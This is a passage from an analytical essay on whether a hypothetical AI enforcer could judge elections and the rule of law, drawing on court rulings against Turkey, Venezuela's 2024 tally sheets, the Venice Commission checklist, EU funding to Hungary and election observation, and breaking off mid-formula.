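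The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Turkey and the other members of the Council of Europe, can rule against a politically motivated detention without statistics on every offender. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict rights only for purposes the Convention permits, so they may detain a suspect to investigate a crime but not to silence a rival.

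Governments often have a legitimate purpose and a hidden one at the same time. The European Court of Human Rights settled how to treat such cases in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). The judges first ask whether the claim of a hidden purpose is a fundamental aspect of the case. If it is, they decide whether that purpose existed and, if there was also a legitimate one, which was predominant. A detention can be lawful under the Convention's other articles and still violate Article 18 if the legitimate purpose was mainly a cover. The predominant purpose can also change while a person is in custody.

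It did so for Ivane Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister. The Court accepted that Georgia first detained him to investigate real suspicions. But one night in December 2013, officials secretly took him from prison to the chief prosecutor, who wanted information about the death of an earlier prime minister and about a former president's bank accounts. The judges concluded, by nine votes to eight, that getting this information had become the main purpose of the detention. They did not accept that Georgia's main aim was to remove him from politics. openDemocracy's *Georgia Strasbourg’s scrutiny of the misuse of power* calls the incident a "smoking gun" and notes that earlier cases had nothing similar.

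In the past, the Court sometimes demanded "direct and incontrovertible proof" of a hidden purpose. It now accepts circumstantial evidence, so long as the inferences are strong, clear and consistent enough to remove reasonable doubt. It can also ask a government for information and draw conclusions if the government does not supply it and has no good explanation, which matters most when only the state has the facts.

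In *Demirtaş v. Turkey (No. 2)*, which the Grand Chamber decided in December 2020, the European Court of Human Rights relied on several kinds of evidence:

- **Treatment of others in the same position.** The government said that members of the AKP and its nationalist ally, the MHP, had also been convicted after losing their immunity. The judges asked about this at the hearing, and the government could not back it up. They took it as established that only opposition members had been detained or convicted.
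- **A change of pace.** Prosecutors had sent parliament reports on Demirtaş before 2014, but nothing came of them until the AKP lost its majority. In July 2015 Erdoğan said that the HDP's leaders "must pay the price", and the investigations multiplied.
- **A wider pattern.** Fourteen HDP members of parliament went into pre-trial detention, as did a number of the party's elected mayors.
- **Timing.** Demirtaş was in custody during the 2017 referendum on giving the president much more power, which he opposed, and during the 2018 presidential election.
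- **A second detention.** On 20 September 2019, the day a court decision made him eligible for release, prosecutors obtained a new detention order over protests in 2014. Erdoğan said the next day that Demirtaş and his co-chair could not be let go.
- **The position of the judges.** Under the constitutional changes of 2017, the president chooses six of the 13 members of the council that appoints, transfers and dismisses judges, and parliament chooses the rest.
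- **Reports by outside bodies.** The Court gave considerable weight to the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, who described laws being used to silence dissent.

The combination of facts, rather than a politician's arrest during a campaign alone, persuaded the judges that Turkey was trying to stifle pluralism and limit political debate. They also found that there had been no reasonable suspicion against Demirtaş in the first place, so the judgment is not a pure example of a sound charge brought for a bad reason. The first ruling in the case, by a smaller chamber in 2018, is closer to that example. The chamber accepted that the suspicion was reasonable but still found that the extensions of his detention had a predominantly political purpose.

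The first kind of evidence is the most useful to an enforcer because it offers a way around the missing data. The enforcer could ask the government for every complaint against a ruling-party mayor and the reason for dropping it, and treat a refusal as evidence against the government. A careful government might respond by prosecuting a few expendable allies, so the enforcer would still have to compare prosecution rates between parties.

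Three of the judges who voted for Merabishvili thought the predominant-purpose test too lenient. They argued that a destructive political motive taints the proceedings whenever it comes to light, and that a political trial need not break any rule of procedure. The majority reasonably worried that under a stricter test, a prosecutor with a strong case could lose it just because the government also welcomed a rival's downfall. But the test is better suited to protecting individual rights than to judging whether an election is fair. If prosecutors pursue only the opposition's offenders, the contest is unfair even when their main purpose in every case is to punish a crime.

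### How Turkey responded

Turkish courts did not act on the 2018 judgment, according to Kurdistan 24's *European court calls for ‘immediate release’ of Kurdish official jailed by Turkey* (2020). An Ankara court ordered Demirtaş's release in September 2019, shortly before the Grand Chamber's hearing, but he stayed in prison because of a conviction in a separate case. The new detention order came two days after the hearing.

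Human Rights Watch's *Turkey release unlawfully jailed opposition politician* (2020) reports that the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ordered Selahattin Demirtaş's immediate release. Turkey argued that his current detention concerned different offences from the earlier one. Expression Interrupted points out that prosecutors then filed a new indictment connected with the current detention, although the Court had treated both detentions as one continuous deprivation of liberty. In 2024 an Ankara court sentenced him to 42 years over the 2014 protests. He was still in prison in November 2025, nine years after his arrest.

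A government can therefore answer a ruling against one detention by opening another. An enforcer would have to rule on whether the person was free, regardless of which case the latest detention order belonged to. It would also have to be much faster than the Strasbourg court, whose final judgment came four years after the arrest, long after the referendum and the presidential election. Even a quick ruling would achieve little unless it carried consequences that Turkey could not ignore.

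### Scoring the 2023 election

Erdoğan won the presidential runoff on 28 May 2023 with 52.2% of the vote. ODIHR's observers found that voters had a genuine choice but that Erdoğan and the ruling parties had an unjustified advantage.

| Item | Score | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | Pass | First round on 14 May, five weeks early |
| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass, disputed | Conscripts could not vote |
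| 3. Secret ballot | Pass | Guaranteed in the constitution |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | Pass | Four presidential candidates, one of whom withdrew |
| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | Pass, disputed | Erdoğan's third candidacy |
| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | Pass | Senior judges elected by the two highest courts |
| 7. Observers admitted | Pass | Foreign observers; Turkish groups had to work through the parties |
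| 8. Results published by polling station | Pass, disputed | Parties received them at once, the public later |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Doubtful | The Supreme Election Council's rulings were final |
| 10. The winner takes office | Pass, disputed | Erdoğan stayed, but one new member of parliament remained in prison |
| Separation of state and party | Fail | Public projects and free household gas promoted during the campaign |
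| Equal treatment of contestants | Fail | Demirtaş in prison, and a case to close the HDP |
| Non-discriminatory access to the media | Fail | State television heavily favoured Erdoğan |

Item 5 resembles Fujimori's third candidacy in Peru. The Turkish constitution allows a president two terms, and Erdoğan had already won in 2014 and 2018. The election council, which has the final word, accepted his candidacy, arguing that the 2017 constitutional changes had restarted the count. The item therefore passes, whereas in Peru the competent court had ruled against Fujimori.

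The prisoner in item 10 is Can Atalay, a lawyer who won a seat in parliament while in prison. The Constitutional Court twice ruled in his favour, but the country's highest criminal court refused to comply and parliament removed him. The item passes because the main winner took office, though an enforcer that checked every seat would record a clear violation.

### What barring İmamoğlu would change

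The next presidential election is due in 2028. If İmamoğlu cannot stand, because of his degree or a final conviction, the election will still pass item 5. The constitution requires every candidate to have a degree, and the rules on bans after a conviction also apply to everyone. Venezuela's administrative bans on candidates are easier to question on procedural grounds. Language models have adhered strongly to rules in experiments, so they might well accept the Turkish rulings as they stand.

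The scores on the fairness items would not change much either, because Turkey already failed all three in 2023. But Levitsky and Way treat an election as noncompetitive when the authorities regularly exclude major candidates, so Turkey could move towards full authoritarianism without any change in its formal score.

After one exclusion, the opposition could still nominate Özel or another popular politician, and might win, as Tisza did in Hungary. But if prosecutors then found a case against the replacement too, the government would in effect be choosing its own opponent. An enforcer could look for that pattern now by recording how soon prosecutors bring a criminal case after someone becomes a serious contender, and whether they ever do the same to anyone in the AKP.

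The constitution bars Erdoğan himself from running again in 2028 unless parliament calls an early election, which takes 360 of its 600 votes. Özel has been demanding an early election within 60 days. If parliament called one, Erdoğan could lawfully stand for a fourth time while İmamoğlu remained excluded. Admitting Erdoğan and excluding İmamoğlu would both satisfy the published criteria.

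## Venezuela in 2024: where procedural checks do detect abuse

For years Venezuela's government won elections on an uneven playing field, while its voting machines counted correctly. In July 2024 the machines recorded a heavy defeat for President Nicolás Maduro, but the National Electoral Council declared him the winner anyway. The abuses in Hungary and Turkey mostly had the proper paperwork, but in Venezuela the council never published results by polling station. A very simple program could have detected that this essential record was missing.

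### Honest machines on a tilted field

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, won the presidency in 1998 and held it until his death in 2013. He lost a referendum in 2007, when voters narrowly rejected his plan to rewrite parts of the constitution. Venezuela has voted entirely by machine since 2004, with paper receipts as a check on the electronic count.

Hugo Chávez's advantage came from money and media. Oil revenue paid for social programmes that voters closely associated with him. He could order every broadcast channel to carry his speeches, at any length. In 2007 his government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular channel that opposed him. In October 2012 he beat Henrique Capriles by 55% to 44%, and Capriles conceded the same night.

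Maduro, his vice-president, inherited the system but was less popular. The economy collapsed, and by June 2024 more than 7.7 million Venezuelans lived abroad. The opposition boycotted Maduro's re-election in 2018. In October 2023 the government and the opposition signed an agreement in Barbados that promised foreign observers and let each side choose its own candidate.

### The ban on María Corina Machado

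Days later María Corina Machado won the main opposition alliance's primary with 93% of the vote. She was already under a 15-year ban from public office, which the government had announced in June, just after she formally entered the race. Officials alleged corruption and support for US sanctions. According to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), they never disclosed the grounds for the decision, even to her. (The Carter Center, founded by the former US president Jimmy Carter, ran the only independent long-term foreign observer mission.)

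Venezuelan law is inconsistent on whether such a ban is legal. Under Article 42 of the constitution, only a final court judgment can suspend political rights. Article 105 of the law on the comptroller general, the state's chief auditor, allows disqualification as an administrative penalty. The Supreme Court upheld Machado's ban in January 2024.

Whether this breaches item 5, which requires published criteria for candidates, depends on how far an enforcer defers to that court. The comptroller law is a published criterion and the highest court approved its use, so a deferential enforcer would find no breach. An enforcer that gave the constitution priority over an ordinary statute would find one without judging anyone's motives, but it would have to overrule the Supreme Court on the meaning of Venezuela's constitution. It could cite as precedent a 2011 ruling by the Inter-American Court of Human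 Rights, which found a similar ban on another opposition politician, Leopoldo López, unlawful because no criminal court had imposed it.

The treatment of Machado's replacement, Corina Yoris, is a clearer breach. Yoris, a university professor, was not banned, but the council's computer system would not accept her registration before the deadline, and the council gave no reason. No published criterion excluded her, so item 5 fails however it is interpreted. The opposition ended up with its third choice, Edmundo González, whom one of its parties had registered as a placeholder.

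### What the machines printed

On 28 July each of the 30,026 polling stations recorded its votes in the same way:

1. A fingerprint unlocked the machine, and the voter chose a candidate on a touchscreen.
2. The machine printed a slip, which the voter checked and put in a box.
3. After the polls closed, the machine printed a tally sheet, or *acta*, with each candidate's total. It carried the signatures of polling staff and party agents, and codes that tied it to that machine's electronic record.
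4. The machine sent the totals to Caracas, and party agents were entitled to a copy of the sheet.
5. At just over half the machines, staff opened the box and counted the slips in public.

Opposition agents and volunteers collected the sheets, photographed them and posted them online. By 1 August anyone could download sheets from 81.7% of the stations. The council announced its own totals twice, both times orally.

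| | Tally sheets | Council, 29 July | Council, 2 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| González | 7,156,462 (67.1%) | 4,445,978 (44.2%) | 5,326,104 (43.18%) |
| Maduro | 3,241,461 (30.4%) | 5,150,092 (51.2%) | 6,408,844 (51.95%) |
| Stations included | 81.7% | 80% | 96.97% |
| Stations with published results | 24,533 | 0 | 0 |

The tally sheets from about four-fifths of the stations show 1.8 million more votes for González than the council reported for him from almost all stations. Counting more stations cannot lower a candidate's total, so the sheets and the council's count cannot both be right.

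The missing stations may well have favoured Maduro. Some officials refused to let opposition agents in or to give them copies. A new rule also required agents to be registered voters at the station where they worked, which kept the opposition out of many new stations in ruling-party strongholds. González's true share was therefore probably below 67%. The Carter Center calculated that he would still have won, by 50.2% to 47.8%, even if all 3,576,544 registered voters at the missing stations had turned out and chosen Maduro.

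This reasoning depends on the sheets being genuine, and the government claimed that the opposition forged them. The Carter Center's team examined several originals as well as the online images and found the expected security features. It also compared the opposition's typed results with the photographs for 100 random stations and found no discrepancies. A Venezuelan fact-checking group matched the sheets against photos and videos that people had posted of results at their own polling stations. It is very hard to imagine how the opposition could have forged all this evidence for more than 24,000 stations within days.

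In the council's first announcement, the totals for Maduro, González and the other candidates are also exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the vote, to the nearest whole vote. The chance of this in a real count of ten million votes is about one in 100 million. Most likely, someone calculated the votes from rounded percentages. A careless official could have done this with genuine percentages, so the pattern alone does not prove fraud. The figures of 2 August do not show this pattern.

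### The observers and the government's reply

The Carter Center asked for polling-station results on 29 July. A day later it withdrew its mission and stated that the election "cannot be considered democratic". The United Nations had sent four election experts, whose narrower task did not include judging the outcome. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) nevertheless found that announcing a result without publishing its details had "no precedent in contemporary democratic elections". The panel checked a small sample of the opposition's tally sheets and found all the security features, but did not review the totals.

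The council's explanation for the missing results, a cyberattack, is weak. Its president said on election night that 80% of the results had arrived despite the attack, and the council could have given the parties the results on a memory stick if its website was down. It also cancelled three audits that might have confirmed an attack. Foreign minister Yván Gil dismissed the UN report as "a series of lies", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

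The National Lawyers Guild, an American association of left-wing lawyers, criticised the Carter Center for demanding the results less than 24 hours after the polls closed. The criticism would have been fair if the council had published them a week later, but it had still not done so when the Carter Center's final report appeared in 2025.

Maduro asked the Supreme Court to verify the result. The court excluded the opposition, published no method or evidence, and confirmed his victory on 22 August. When two other candidates asked it to annul that ruling, the court replied that the matter was already decided.

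### A rule that needs no judgement

Suppose an AI enforcer follows one rule: no polling-station results, no certification. In 2024 it would have worked like this:

1. Before the vote, the enforcer stores the official list of polling stations and the number of voters registered at each. The council gave the parties such a list.
2. When the council declares a winner on 29 July, the enforcer looks for a published result from every station. It finds none out of 30,026.
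3. It withholds certification and allows seven more days, in case the technical problem is real. The council may deliver the data in any readable form.
4. On 5 August it looks again, still finds nothing, and rules that it cannot certify the election.

The enforcer doesn't have to judge motives, how much unfairness is too much, or even who won. But it must not accept the Supreme Court's 22 August ruling in place of the data, or it would reverse a correct decision.

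The same rule would have flagged the election of a constituent assembly in 2017 and a referendum in 2023, when the council also withheld detailed results. The company that supplied the machines for the 2017 vote left Venezuela after a dispute over the announced result. Peru's 2000 election would also have failed, although nobody showed the count there was false. A flag therefore means outsiders cannot verify the result, which is a good reason to refuse certification but not proof of fraud.

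A government that expected this rule could publish invented results for every station. The enforcer would then have to check that no station had more votes than voters, that the station results added up to the national total, and that they matched the parties' copies of the tally sheets. A careful forger would pass the first two checks. The third is hard to beat, but it depends on an opposition organised enough to put agents in most polling stations and bring the copies out. In 2024 the opposition had done this, which may be why the council published no station results.

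### When the government controls enforcement

People flagged the same problem within two days, but Maduro stayed in office. More than 20 countries and international organisations called for Venezuela to release the results. Venezuela expelled diplomats from seven Latin American countries that had complained. The UN panel noted reports of over 20 deaths and more than 1,000 detentions in the first days of protest. ABC News' *UN rights experts decry worsening repression in Venezuela* reported that separate UN investigators had found that the government had intensified its harshest methods of repression. González fled to Spain in September, Machado went into hiding, and Maduro began his new term in January 2025.

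A ruling can still influence people whom the government does not control. In EEAS's *Venezuela* (2024), the EU's foreign policy chief used the UN report to argue that the announced results were unsubstantiated. An enforcer could have more influence if foreign governments or lenders had agreed beforehand to act on its rulings, for instance by freezing payments. But outside pressure may achieve little, as Venezuela's earlier experience shows. In 2019 the opposition-controlled parliament refused to recognise Maduro's second term and swore in its own leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. Many foreign governments recognised Guaidó, and the country was under international sanctions, but Maduro kept control of the army and the ministries. Guaidó left the country in 2023.

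Maduro eventually lost power through force rather than a ruling on the election. US troops captured him in January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug-related charges, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over for what was meant to be 90 days and is still in office, according to i24NEWS's *Machado returns to Venezuela after 10 months abroad* (2026). Machado returned to Venezuela in October. The United States supports a plan under which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). On 3 December there was still no election date. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date*, reports that Machado wants a vote in 2027 and that the US plan would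 change the Supreme Court and the electoral council first. The court changes have begun, and a list of candidates is open to challenge until 5 December, according to Eljuri (2026), in *Publican lista de candidatos a altos cargos del TSJ*.

### Scoring 2012 and 2024

| Item | 2012 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | Pass | Pass: months earlier than usual, but no fixed date in law |
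| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass | Doubtful: about 69,000 of 5.5 million adults abroad on the register |
| 3. Secret ballot | Pass | Pass, disputed: party workers noting who had voted |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | Pass | Pass: ten candidates |
| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | Pass, disputed: the ban on López | Fail: Yoris, and arguably Machado |
| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | Pass | Pass, disputed: previous members out five years early |
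| 7. Observers admitted | Pass, disputed: no EU or OAS mission | Pass, disputed: EU invitation withdrawn |
| 8. Results published by polling station | Pass | Fail |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Pass | Doubtful: a secret review |
| 10. The winner takes office | Pass, disputed: Chávez too ill to take the oath | Fail |
| Separation of state and party | Fail | Fail |
| Equal treatment of contestants | Doubtful | Fail |
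| Non-discriminatory access to the media | Fail | Fail |

The finding that Venezuela failed item 10 in 2024 depends on the opposition's tally sheets. An enforcer using only official sources would have known only that the declared winner took office.

There was also plenty for the fairness items to detect in 2024. The Carter Center's observers saw public buses taking people to Maduro's rallies in Maracaibo. A Venezuelan observer group surveyed its 674 observers, and 68% had seen or knew of regional and local officials campaigning. Collecting those findings took hundreds of people several weeks, whereas checking item 8 took one look at a website.

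### How a regime leaves the category

A competitive authoritarian regime can become more democratic, as Mexico did, or become fully authoritarian by no longer letting elections decide who governs. Levitsky and Way classed Venezuela as fully authoritarian in their 2020 article, after the boycotted election of 2018. The 2024 campaign moved it partway back toward competitive authoritarianism. The opposition had a candidate on the ballot, a message that reached voters and majority support, so Maduro had reason to fear losing.

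Maduro's response to his defeat showed that the regime was no longer competitive. The electoral council's figures put González 24 percentage points below his share on the tally sheets, a far larger distortion than the fraud in Serbia and Ukraine, which Levitsky and Way still counted as competitive. Maduro's fraud also succeeded, and Venezuela's supreme court endorsed the false result. In Ukraine in 2004, by contrast, the supreme court ordered a new runoff, which the opposition won, so the election still decided who governed.

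Chávez could allow an honest count in 2012 because he had enough votes to win. Maduro did not have enough in 2024, even with the state's money and media behind him. The formal items detected abuse only after the government's other advantages could no longer win it the election.

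## Checklists already in use: the European Union, the Venice Commission and election observers

People already do much of what an AI enforcer would do. The European Union pays or withholds money depending on whether governments meet legal conditions. The Venice Commission publishes a checklist for assessing the rule of law, and election observers compare what they see with a list of commitments. A machine might avoid the difficulties that come from human weakness, but those that come from the checklists themselves would remain.

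### The Frankenstate

Kim Lane Scheppele made the best-known argument against such checklists. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (2013), she called Viktor Orbán's Hungary a "Frankenstate", a state assembled from reasonable democratic institutions that do harm in combination. "If one approaches the monster with a checklist, the monster will pass the test," she wrote. She made the same case in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013), published in the journal *Governance*.

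Some democracies have only two serious parties, and some have no independent ombudsman, so a checklist cannot reasonably require a third serious party or an ombudsman. But a country that combines a single-chamber parliament, one dominant party and no independent body to audit the government may still be in trouble. When critics objected to a Hungarian law, Orbán's supporters could name a respectable democracy with the same law.

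Some of the changes would have raised Hungary's score. Long terms and election by a two-thirds majority are standard ways to protect an office from the sitting government, but Fidesz had enough seats to fill every such post itself. Citing efficiency, Fidesz also let the head of a new judicial office and the chief prosecutor move any case to any court, so its appointees could choose who heard politically sensitive cases.

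*Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, a 2016 draft by Scheppele, describes how Hungary combined electoral rules from Germany and Italy. Germany let the size of its electoral districts vary from the average by up to 25%, although the Venice Commission recommends no more than 10%. This matters little in Germany because the seats from party lists restore proportionality. Hungary used the same 25% limit when it first redrew its districts, but its list seats do not have that effect. It also took from Italy the idea of compensating the winner with extra list votes.

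The effect is easiest to see in a small parliament with ten district seats and ten list seats. Suppose a million people vote, and everyone chooses the same party on both ballots:

| | Six small districts | Four large districts | Whole country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters in each district | 85,000 | 122,500 | 1,000,000 in total |
| Party A's share of the vote | 58% | 40% | 49.2% |
| Districts won by Party A | 6 | 0 | 6 of 10 |

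All ten districts are within 25% of the average size of 100,000. Party A wins six of them with slightly fewer votes overall than Party B. The German method divides all 20 seats in proportion to votes, so each party gets ten. Under the Hungarian method, the ten list seats split evenly and Party A keeps its lead from the districts, winning 11 seats to 9. Winner compensation makes no difference here because the parties are so close, but it gives a party extra seats when it wins most districts comfortably.

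An inspector who checked only the district sizes would have to give both countries the same mark.

Scheppele's argument remains a good account of how Hungary's institutions worked, but it was less accurate as a forecast. She expected such governments to leave their challengers "hopeless odds", but Orbán lost in 2026. She was right, however, that his appointees would still hold the offices a new government depended on. ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* summarises an interview in which she names the Constitutional Court, judicial checks and the electoral system as her priorities for repair.

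A checklist fails in the way she describes if it covers institutions one at a time, but it could also cover how they work together. Her examples suggest one possible item: "Can officials chosen by a previous majority bring down the government?" In Hungary they could, because the Fiscal Council could veto the budget and the president could dissolve parliament if no budget passed by the deadline. Scheppele adds that the law set no deadline for the veto, so the council could wait until it was too late to pass another budget.

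But somebody has to think of the question first, and she could describe this trap because she knew Hungarian law very well. A country with 30 important institutions has 435 possible pairs of them and 4,060 possible groups of three. A committee could not study them all, but an AI system could at least trace what each group can block. Most groups would be harmless, and many would be ordinary checks and balances. The system would still need a way to tell a trap from a safeguard, and that depends partly on who holds the offices.

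### The Venice Commission's Rule of Law Checklist

The Venice Commission's *Rule of Law Checklist* (2016) anticipates much of this reply. It has five main headings: legality, legal certainty, prevention of abuse of powers, equality before the law, and access to justice. Each heading has general questions, more detailed ones and a few paragraphs of explanation. Most of the questions concern legal safeguards, but the commission added some about practice because laws can exist "only in the books".

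The introduction warns users against "any mechanical application of specific elements of the checklist". A country doesn't have to satisfy every item. The assessor should consider which ones it fails, how badly, and "in what combination", which is almost exactly what Scheppele said checklists leave out.

The Venice Commission's *Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) keeps most of this structure and adds main headings for checks and balances and for constitutional review. The commission says democratic decline since 2016 has shown how much both matter. The new version also covers powerful private companies, AI, and how to restore the rule of law after a government has damaged it.

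Several of the questions bear directly on the abuses in Hungary and Turkey:

| Question in the 2025 checklist, shortened | Abuse it could detect | What a literal reader might accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are there rules to prevent concentration of the media market? | The KESMA merger in Hungary | Hungary had merger control, though the government exempted KESMA from it |
| Are there independent, non-political bodies in the field of electoral law? | The one-sided Hungarian election commission | Its seven elected members belonged to no party |
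| Is there an effective remedy against unequal application of the law? | Selective prosecution in Turkey | Defendants could appeal, one case at a time |
| Are constitutional amendments excluded from expedited procedures? | Rushed changes to the Hungarian constitution | A rule on paper that allows a very short consultation |

The last question applies to both sides in Hungary, since Fidesz and Tisza each changed the constitution with little consultation. The 2025 checklist recognises that a new government may have to balance one part of the rule of law against another when it repairs the damage, but gives no formula for doing so.

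A careful lawyer could use these questions to find most of what went wrong in Hungary. But the lawyer would need to know how each institution behaved and judge how serious the failures were together. The checklist has no weights, pass mark or list of dangerous combinations, so two assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about the country.

The drafters intended this. Biagi's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission* quotes one of them, Rafael Bustos Gisbert, as saying that the checklist is not a test with "right/wrong" answers. He adds that a rule that makes sense in one country can be extremely harmful in another where it serves a different function. This approach answers Scheppele's objection by relying on the assessor's judgement, which makes the checklist a good guide for an expert but a poor set of instructions for an enforcer whose rulings must be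 predictable.

Other institutions nevertheless want to use it as a common standard. The EU cites it in the method for its annual rule-of-law reports. A draft resolution in a report by PACE (2026), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, would apply it when monitoring countries and following up election observation. The committee responsible adopted the draft unanimously in April 2026. The Venice Commission assesses a country only on request, so a government can go unexamined until someone asks.

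An AI enforcer would itself have trouble passing the checklist. If a public authority bases a decision on an AI system, the people affected should be able to learn the reasons and who is responsible for a mistake. According to Biagi, AI may assist judges but may not decide cases fully automatically. An AI enforcer that ruled on constitutional guarantees would do much the same work as a constitutional court, so on this view a human body would have to adopt its rulings before they took effect.

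### Ten billion euros for judicial independence

The Venice Commission can only advise, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can withhold money. In 2022 it suspended most of Hungary's EU funding over corruption and the rule of law. Under the rules for the EU's regional funds, a country must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights in practice before it can draw on the money. The charter guarantees access to an independent court, and the European Commission had concluded that Hungary's courts were not independent enough.

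To meet the condition, Hungary had to make four changes:

- give the National Judicial Council, whose members are judges elected by other judges, more power over the head of the court administration, whom parliament elects;
- reduce political influence on the Curia, the supreme court;
- let judges send questions to the EU's Court of Justice without interference;
- stop public authorities from challenging final judgments before the Constitutional Court.

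The Hungarian parliament passed the reforms in May 2023. On 13 December the Commission decided that Hungary now met the condition, which made it eligible to claim about €10.2 billion. The decision remained unpublished, as eucrim's *Spotlight AG* points out. (eucrim is a journal on EU criminal law.)

The timing looked bad because EU leaders were meeting the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room during the decision, and the other leaders approved the talks. In *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins*, Freund (2025) asks whether the Commission used EU money to buy Orbán's approval. Daniel Freund is a Green member of the European Parliament who helped start the lawsuit that followed, so he is not a neutral source.

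The European Parliament sued the Commission in 2024, in Case C-225/24, after its own lawyers had assessed the claim. It argued that the Commission had wrongly found Hungary's courts to be independent, had not explained its decision properly, and had misused its powers.

On 12 February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the decision. Reuters' *EU court should annul resumption of EU payments to Hungary, adviser says* (2026) reports her view that the required reforms had not yet taken effect. Hungary had to meet every milestone before receiving the money, according to Euronews (2026). She also said that the Commission owed an explanation to EU citizens as well as to Hungary. But she found too little evidence that the Commission had misused its powers, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026).

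Her opinion does not bind the court, though the judges usually reach the same result as their advocates general. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet. Orbán called repaying the money "absurd", according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment 'absurd' as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*. If the court annuls the decision, the government that replaced him may have to repay the money.

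If Ćapeta is right, the Commission certified reforms that existed largely on paper. An AI enforcer could easily repeat this mistake by finding the new law in the official gazette and marking the condition as met. A better rule would require evidence that the reforms were in force and courts were applying them. Even that rule might have missed a lot, since the Constitutional Court could still overturn the Curia in the ruling party's favour, as it did during the 2026 campaign.

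If Freund's suspicion is right, the problem was a conflict of interest, because the Commission needed Hungary's cooperation on Ukraine while it was judging Hungary's courts. An enforcer with no other business with the government would have had nothing to trade, which is an argument for giving the job to an AI. The people who control the money could still ignore its ruling or change the condition, but they would have to overrule a published finding, which would at least make the conflict of interest visible.

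Under Orbán, Hungary passed laws because it risked losing EU money, but much of the funding stayed frozen until he left office. In October 2026 the EU lifted its separate anti-corruption restrictions, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). In November the Commission partly approved another €10 billion from the EU's recovery fund, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

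### How ODIHR turns observation into findings

ODIHR has no money to withhold. Its influence depends on whether people believe its reports, and it has developed a careful method for producing them.

1. Some months before an election, a small team visits the country and recommends what kind of mission to send.
2. A core team of specialists arrives several weeks before the vote. Its members analyse the election law, the election administration, the campaign, the media and complaints. For the main broadcasters, they measure how much time each party gets and whether the tone is positive, neutral or negative.
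3. Long-term observers work in pairs around the country, where they attend rallies and talk to officials, candidates and journalists.
4. Short-term observers join them for election day. Each pair visits a series of polling stations, fills in the same form at each one and gives an overall rating.
5. The core team combines the forms with its own analysis. It publishes preliminary findings, usually the day after the vote, and a final report with recommendations some months later.

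The team measures all of this against the Copenhagen commitments, other international standards and the country's own law. The forms produce figures that anyone can compare, but much of the rest needs judgement. For example, specialists combine interviews, documents and what observers saw at rallies to decide whether a governing party and the state have become too close.

ODIHR does not declare whether an election was "free and fair", because it considers the phrase too simple for a process with so many parts. In Hungary in 2026, observers rated polling positively almost everywhere, but the campaign lacked a level playing field. A single verdict would either have rewarded the government for that campaign or risked suggesting that the count was false. ODIHR also leaves the validity of the result to the country's own institutions. Its recommendations are meant to improve the next election,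 and it needs governments to keep inviting it.

The drawback is that anyone acting on a report must turn it into a verdict. A lender must either release the money or withhold it, unless the agreement provides for partial payments. Diplomats and journalists therefore search the opening paragraphs for a phrase that sounds like a pass or a fail. Governments do the same, and quote the sentence about the orderly vote.

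An AI enforcer would have to issue a verdict, because its rulings would trigger consequences. But it could keep most of ODIHR's detail by publishing separate findings for voting, counting, media and state resources, with a different consequence for each.

### Bias in observers' verdicts

Many other organisations observe elections, and most are more willing to give verdicts. The political scientist Judith Kelley has studied whether those verdicts match the evidence. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an International IDEA discussion paper that summarises her work, she notes that observers have no uniform standards and sometimes disagree about the same election. When they disagree, outsiders have little basis for deciding whom to trust.

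Kelley's book *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) uses data on more than 600 observer missions and about 1,300 national elections, along with closer studies of fifteen countries. She recorded the problems that observers described and their overall verdicts, and coded US State Department accounts of the same elections as a second source. This let her test whether anything apart from the quality of an election influenced the verdict. She found five biases:

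- Observers treated unfair laws and the abuse of state resources more leniently than blatant cheating on election day.
- They were gentler when an election was bad but better than the last one.
- They were more likely to endorse an election that followed violence, perhaps because they feared that criticism would cause more.
- They went easier on governments with close ties to the countries or donors behind the mission.
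- Intergovernmental organisations with many undemocratic members criticised less.

These are statistical patterns, so they cannot prove that any particular verdict was dishonest. Observers may also have known things about an election that neither set of reports recorded.

An AI enforcer might do better on several of these. It would have no donors to please, and its designers could tell it to ignore whether the last election was worse. The leniency after violence is harder to dismiss. People may die if a correct ruling starts a riot, and somebody would have to decide whether the enforcer should take that into account.

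The first bias matters most for competitive authoritarianism because it means that even human observers, who have seen the campaign and know the country, tend to forgive the abuses that the ten formal items omit. Blatant fraud is easier to prove and to explain in a headline than these abuses are. A machine using the formal checklist would ignore them in every case.

### Why leaders who cheat invite observers

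By 2006, foreign observers attended about four in five national elections, even though leaders who intend to cheat seem to have good reason to keep them out. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde 2011) traces how this happened, using data on elections from 1960 to 2006. Honest governments started inviting observers to show that they were committed to democracy. Foreign governments rewarded them with aid and recognition, so dishonest leaders invited observers too. Eventually so many countries invited observers that refusing them suggested a government planned to cheat.

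A simple inequality captures the choice. A leader who plans to cheat should invite observers if

*(1 − q) × B − q × C > −R*

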